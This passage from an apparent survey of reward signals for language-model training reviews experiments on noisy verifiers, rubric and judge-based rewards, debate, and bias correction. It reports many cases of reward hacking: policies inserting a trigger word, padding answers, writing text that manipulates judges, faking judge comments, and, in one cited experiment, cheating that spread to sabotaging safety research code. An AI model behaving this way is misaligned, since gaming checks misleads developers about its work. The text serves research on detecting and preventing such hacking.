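Like random label noise, random mistakes by a check weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If the check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of what the answers look like, the signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect check. Training can tolerate many such mistakes. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of MATH problems, against 75.9% without the errors. The tolerance varies between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers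 reversed the rewards on 30% of questions.

A check's mistakes are much more dangerous when the policy can trigger them by what it writes. In another experiment, the check accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The policy learned to include the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it, because correct answers earned the reward more reliably.

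Leaky checks don't always do this much damage. In one study, ordinary weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. When Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened an exact check in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the policy learned to pad its answers. Its score under the weak check reached 0.940, while its true score fell modestly, from 0.731 to 0.667.

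A developer can't reliably tell from the training record alone that wrong answers are passing the check, because they look the same there as right ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They recommend audits, in which someone checks a sample of answers by a more reliable method and feeds the results back into training. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

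Some policies can also tamper with the test program, and the effects may spread beyond the tests. In November 2025, Anthropic described an experiment on coding tasks from its production training that were known to be exploitable. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks. Once the model began to cheat during reinforcement learning, it also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging safety research code and cooperating with malicious requests. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable largely prevented the worse behaviour in other evaluations, although the model still cheated. Because the researchers chose the tasks and supplied the documents, the experiment shows that cheating can have these effects but doesn't measure how often it does.

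### Computer-checked proofs

When the policy writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The kernel would reject the claim that 10% of 50 is 10, even if a later error cancelled it out. The label on a pair of formal proofs therefore depends on the whole argument.

The kernel verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem. If a translator accidentally writes a theorem about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion about them is provable, because no such numbers exist. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that recorded 4,833 findings across five benchmarks of formal problems. The findings included empty statements like this one and statements that couldn't be proved.

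Formal proofs have also been harder for models to write than ordinary ones. In 2025, the best formal prover compared in *The Open Proof Corpus* solved less than 19% of a set of university contest problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the subset tested. Formal proving has improved a great deal since then, but it still helps only with mathematics and with software that has a precise specification, and most questions people ask a model involve neither.

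### Gains that don't come from the labels

A policy can improve after outcome-based training even if the rewards don't favour correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several such rewards. Its score on a set of MATH problems rose by about 21 points with random rewards and 24 with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 29 with rewards for correct answers. The spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

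Random rewards favour no answer on average, so something else must explain the gain. The researchers traced part of it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping reinforces what the model already tends to write. Qwen often worked through problems by writing code, which suited these questions, and training made it do so more often. Llama and OLMo had no equally useful tendency for training to reinforce.

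Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also from 2025, found that Qwen models could complete many of the same test problems when given only part of their text. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have memorised, only correct rewards consistently improved performance.

An outcome check may also mark correct answers as wrong. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers used a model's answers that had been marked wrong as labels, but 16.4% of them were correct because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed a match. Training on these labels alone still lowered scores on MATH problems by 9 points.

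Correct rewards can also work mainly through sharpening, which makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already reach. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through training with correct rewards. Its first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but before training it could already solve 94.5% of them when given 256 attempts.

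Training a control model on random labels, as Turtel and colleagues did for forecasts, shows how much of a gain comes from the labels. Repeating the test on another model family guards against results that hold only for Qwen, the base model in much of this research.

### Behaviour outside the checked tasks

Outcome-based training can change how a model behaves on tasks that no check covers. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or is irrelevant to the task. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a clock to give the current time in a particular town. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, so the correct response was to say it couldn't help.

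Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K alone made both kinds of hallucination steadily more common, although those problems involve no tools. The increase was larger when the training tasks required tools, especially if the model had to reason before acting:

| Training | Invents or misuses a tool when it has none | When it has only an irrelevant one | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
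| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use after reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, as the last column shows, so it may have learned more thoroughly that tool calls earn rewards. The result on GSM8K is harder to explain that way. The size of the effect also varies a lot between models. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised the two rates only from 5.1% to 8.8% and from 46.6% to 50.7%.

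A broad loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause. After the training with reasoning, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and it became better at using available tools. Instructions in the prompt barely reduced the hallucinations. DPO reduced them more but made the model substantially less useful.

The usual reward scheme may contribute to this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, admitting ignorance scores no higher than a wrong guess, and a guess is sometimes right. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, only 114 of more than 1,700 failed proofs included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem. Developers could add tasks where declining is correct, and reward it, but they would have to anticipate when a model should decline.

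## Substitutes when no outcome can be checked

A condolence letter, a short story or advice about changing careers has no single correct answer to check against. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that language models lag on tasks such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, and that developers train for them largely with labels from human experts or ratings from other models. In Zhou's mathematics experiments, the best remedy was to have the judge write its own answer first. That doesn't carry over to these tasks, because a good story needn't match the one the judge wrote.

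When developers can't check an outcome, they can have the judge reason for longer, give it a checklist, have a critic look for flaws in the policy's answers, or use a few human labels to correct the judge's. Some of these methods add information from outside the policy and the judge, such as a doctor's view of what a good answer must contain. Others only make better use of information the models already have.

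### Judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons is harder to hack. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as their standard of quality, much as Gao and colleagues had used a large reward model. It scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, some immediately and others after reasoning. They then used each Qwen3 model as the judge when training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO.

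By the end of training, every policy trained with a judge that scored immediately had hacked it. The judge's scores approached 9 while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. With larger judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores peaked higher and declined later, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write text that manipulates a judge instead of doing what the user asked. The researchers discovered this by reading the answers. The scores from gpt-oss-120b had suggested success, rising slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the instructions for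 gpt-oss-120b to target the pattern didn't help.

Unlike the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score from gpt-oss-120b rose while the policies exploited the judge, so it did not reveal the problem. This may be because the judges were trained to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b before they were trained to predict its scores. Judges trained only to predict the scores agreed with gpt-oss-120b nearly as well (85.1 against 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter judge, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained with them got undeservedly high scores only from the judge, not from gpt-oss-120b. Imitating the reasoning may have given the judges the larger model's weaknesses too, so that the same outputs got undeservedly high scores from both.

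As Raychev and colleagues had found, a judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to whether policies would hack it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first reached 87.8, above the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but policies still hacked it. Policies exploited an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that wrote 200. When gpt-oss-120b evaluated the results, policies trained with either judge did worse than those trained with one that wrote 982.

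Reasoning by itself adds no outside information. These judges did learn about quality from a larger model, but only as much as that model could provide.

People's reasons for their choices can provide more guidance than the choices alone. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, point out that a judge can go wrong by applying a criterion carelessly or by choosing the wrong criterion. Rewarding it only for the right verdict gives little guidance about which criterion to choose. They therefore used pairs for which annotators had also written a sentence or two explaining their preference. The judge first wrote an evaluation without seeing the explanation. The same model was then given the explanation and computed probabilities for each next token of that evaluation. Training moved the judge's probabilities without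 the explanation towards those with it. Tokens that named or defined criteria made up 16.7% of the evaluations but accounted for 44.4% of the total difference between the two sets of probabilities.

On subjective categories, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges rewarded only for their verdicts, while the two methods performed similarly on objective categories. These figures come from fixed pairs of answers, so a policy trained against the better judge might still learn to exploit it.

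### A checklist instead of one verdict

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a particular prompt. It settles what matters before the judge sees any answer, and it replaces one broad question (is this answer good?) with several narrower ones. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the answer's score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

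Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan. The weights below for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions a painkiller | 0.3 | Yes | No |
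| Avoids recommending ice or butter | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Answer A wins, although a judge giving one overall verdict might have preferred B for its careful advice about doctors. Developers can use the scores to label a preference pair or to reward the model in reinforcement learning. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, which a program can check.

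Gunjal and colleagues had stronger models use reference answers to write a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy whose judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a checklist. Results were best when the judge saw the whole checklist and gave one overall rating, rather than separate verdicts that were added up. Using a single generic checklist for every question did worse.

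In a smaller experiment with 3,500 prompts, they varied what the judge had to go on:

| Guidance for the judge | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The reference answers provide the outside information, and using them to write the rubrics added 3.9 points. Rubrics written without reference answers still contained knowledge from the stronger model that wrote them. However, GPT-4o mini also graded the answers in the main HealthBench comparison, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o mini accepts. A multiple-choice science test avoids this problem, and the relative gain on that test was at most 7%.

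In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) kept the physicians' criteria but used no separate judge. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations, with about 11 criteria each, and the model graded its own answers as it trained. On 1,000 harder conversations graded by GPT-4.1, its score rose from 0.147 to 0.500. The score reached 0.446 when a frozen copy of the model did the grading during training.

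This is a much larger gain than most self-rewarding loops achieve, probably because physicians had already decided what a good answer contains and the model only had to check whether those things were there. The model still graded leniently, scoring its own pre-training-run answers at 0.288 on the harder conversations, nearly twice what GPT-4.1 gave them. Training also made the answers longer, less concise and harder to read. Gains were smaller when the conversations and criteria were synthetic. The main training and test sets came from the same benchmark, so the policy may have partly learned what HealthBench's physicians tend to list.

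### How policies exploit rubrics

A judge asked narrower questions is less likely to be swayed by how impressive an answer is as a whole, but it can still get each question wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b checking answers against rubric criteria. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria on which the policy had newly earned credit. The table shows the share of that credit, by weight, that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

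| Questions | GPT-4o mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini, the policy was therefore mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve by the end. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With gpt-oss-120b, the score was still rising at the end. The early peak also casts some doubt on the earlier HealthBench results, which relied on GPT-4o mini.

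Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer had only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, the judge accepted something related but different, such as a damp cloth in place of running water. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

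They also found a way to tell when learning has stopped without consulting a better judge. For a prompt $x$ with rubric $C$, they sampled answers $o$ from the policy while it could see the rubric, and computed

$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\log\pi(o|x) - \log\pi(o|x,C)\big]$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, because the policy assigns those answers a lower probability without the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as with it. In all four training runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the frontier judges, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very close to it.

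A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred it to the starting model only if they had the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In the burn example, an answer could meet all four criteria, falsely claim that burns never leave scars, and still get full marks.

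Empty claims can earn credit too. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", which judges give for general assurances when the required content is missing. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies gained marks by claiming that their answers were correct. At one point in training, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score no longer distinguished between them.

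*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the policy doesn't keep training against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Giving a rubric to a judge that scores immediately doesn't seem to be enough. When Liu and colleagues gave such a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, its agreement with that model improved, but policies still hacked the judge.

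### Debate

In debate, a second model argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy this way on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon passed the judge.

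The policy plays both solver and critic, with different prompts. The solver writes a solution, and the critic writes a short argument against it. The judge then reads the problem, the solution and the criticism, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used verifiable rewards.

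| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (plain RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key (verifiable rewards) | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between plain RLAIF and the answer key. The gain was only 2 points, based on a comparison of four debate runs with three runs that used the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate was better at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

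After accuracy peaked, training with the judge alone kept raising rewards while accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that stays near its peak is therefore more useful than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

The judge's performance explains some of the difference. With no critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, and 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With a critic, that relationship stayed stable for much longer.

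Debate worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. Without a limit, the arguments grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

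Training also rewards the critic for getting correct solutions rejected. Some prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the critic used bold text and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They can tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. However, a judge that responds to capitals may overlook real mistakes.

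Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which this problem got worse during training. Training through debate also made that study's language model more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had already mastered most of the study's easier problem set, and suggest that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason. Both studies found that debate can improve the solver and that critics tend to exploit the judge, but they disagree on whether debate makes judging more reliable overall.

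The judge's ability also matters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, one round of criticism gave much less protection. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics and found that it beat one-sided argument only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Earlier, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a 4-point rise in judges' accuracy after debate training, but no such improvement from training a model to argue unopposed.

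In preliminary work, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose the mistakes in a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that saw a single solution, because the preferences between solutions depended on more than correctness.

Rewards from the judge differed less between training and held-out problems than rewards from the answer key did. Kenton and colleagues tentatively suggest that learning to persuade a judge transfers more easily than learning mathematics, because a weakness in the judge can be exploited on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, the small gap is no evidence that the policy has learned the task.

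Debate rewards the policy for using its existing knowledge to argue against its own solutions, but adds no outside information about the answer. A critic trained with the answer key learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. These experiments all used problems with definite answers. On a question of taste or values, a critic may have no decisive mistake to point out, and nobody yet knows whether debate training helps there.

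### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A small set of human labels supplies the very judgements that an AI judge is supposed to imitate. Adding them to a large AI-labelled set does little to remove the judge's bias, because the AI labels outnumber them. The correction that Xia and colleagues tested on summaries instead subtracts an estimate of that bias from the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac1N\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}}\ell(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{trusted}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

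Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair, $\hat z$ is the judge's label and $z$ is the trusted label. There are $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ trusted pairs, and the judge also labels the trusted pairs. The weights $w_i$ are all 1 if both sets of answers came from the same source.

The bracket is zero whenever the judge agrees with the trusted label. When they disagree, it equals the policy's margin in favour of the trusted choice. In the worked pair from the first section, swapping the labels raised the loss by 0.5, which was the margin. Subtracting that margin trains the policy further towards the answer people preferred.

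Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, while people pick it 50% of the time. Let $m$ be the policy's margin in favour of the longer answer. Ordinary DPO on the judge's labels minimises $-0.6\log\sigma(m)-0.4\log\sigma(-m)$, which rewards length. On the trusted pairs, the loss with the judge's labels minus the loss with people's labels averages $-0.1m$. Subtracting this difference changes both weights to 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the margin is zero.

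The correction can be no more precise than the measurement of the judge's bias. With 400 trusted pairs, human labels alone would estimate how often people prefer the longer answer with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with people on 12% of pairs, adding the AI labels and correcting for the bias lowers the standard error to about 1.7 points. If it disagrees on 37%, the standard error rises to 3.0 points, and the human labels alone give a better estimate. The theory of Xia and colleagues also implies that fewer trusted labels are enough when the judge disagrees with people less often.

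Their method also relies on several assumptions:

- The two sets of prompts are alike, and a Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences.
- The trusted labels are right. If annotators share the judge's taste for long answers, the correction leaves it in place.
- The trusted pairs cover the kinds of answer found in the AI-labelled set. If both answers in a trusted pair are twice as likely to come from the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs, that pair gets a weight of 4. If some kind of answer never appears among the trusted pairs, no weight can make up for it.

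In practice, a classifier estimated the weights, and using them raised the win rate on summarisation only from 74.0% to 74.6%.

Xia and colleagues also tested the correction on dialogue, using a judge altered to favour text it could predict more easily. As in the summarisation test, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the "human" labels. When trusted labels made up 20% of the data, the correction raised the win rate from 57.0% to 59.7%, compared with 64.5% when all the labels were reliable. When GPT-6 Luna graded the answers, the win rate rose from 53.8% to 55.4%, which could be due to chance. In a test of writing positive film reviews, another model stood in for people, and the correction raised the win rate over the starting model from 83.1% to 86.8%.

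The correction did better with more trusted labels. On summarisation, it raised the win rate by 2.4 points when trusted labels made up 5% of the data and by 3.8 points when they made up 30%. When GPT-6 Luna graded the outputs, the gain at 5% was only 0.4 points. A related method that collects new AI judgements during training was less reliable. With 30% trusted labels, its win rate under GPT-6 Luna was 63.5%, compared with 68.8% without the correction.

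The altered judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time, which is a hard test for the method. With agreement this low, training on the small trusted set alone might have worked as well, but the main comparisons don't include a policy trained that way.

The trusted labels also measure the judge's mistakes only on the answers that people labelled. In the rubric and debate experiments, policies learned to write answers that the judge marked less accurately than their earlier ones. A correction estimated before training would miss these new mistakes, so developers who train in several rounds would need to collect some human labels in each round.
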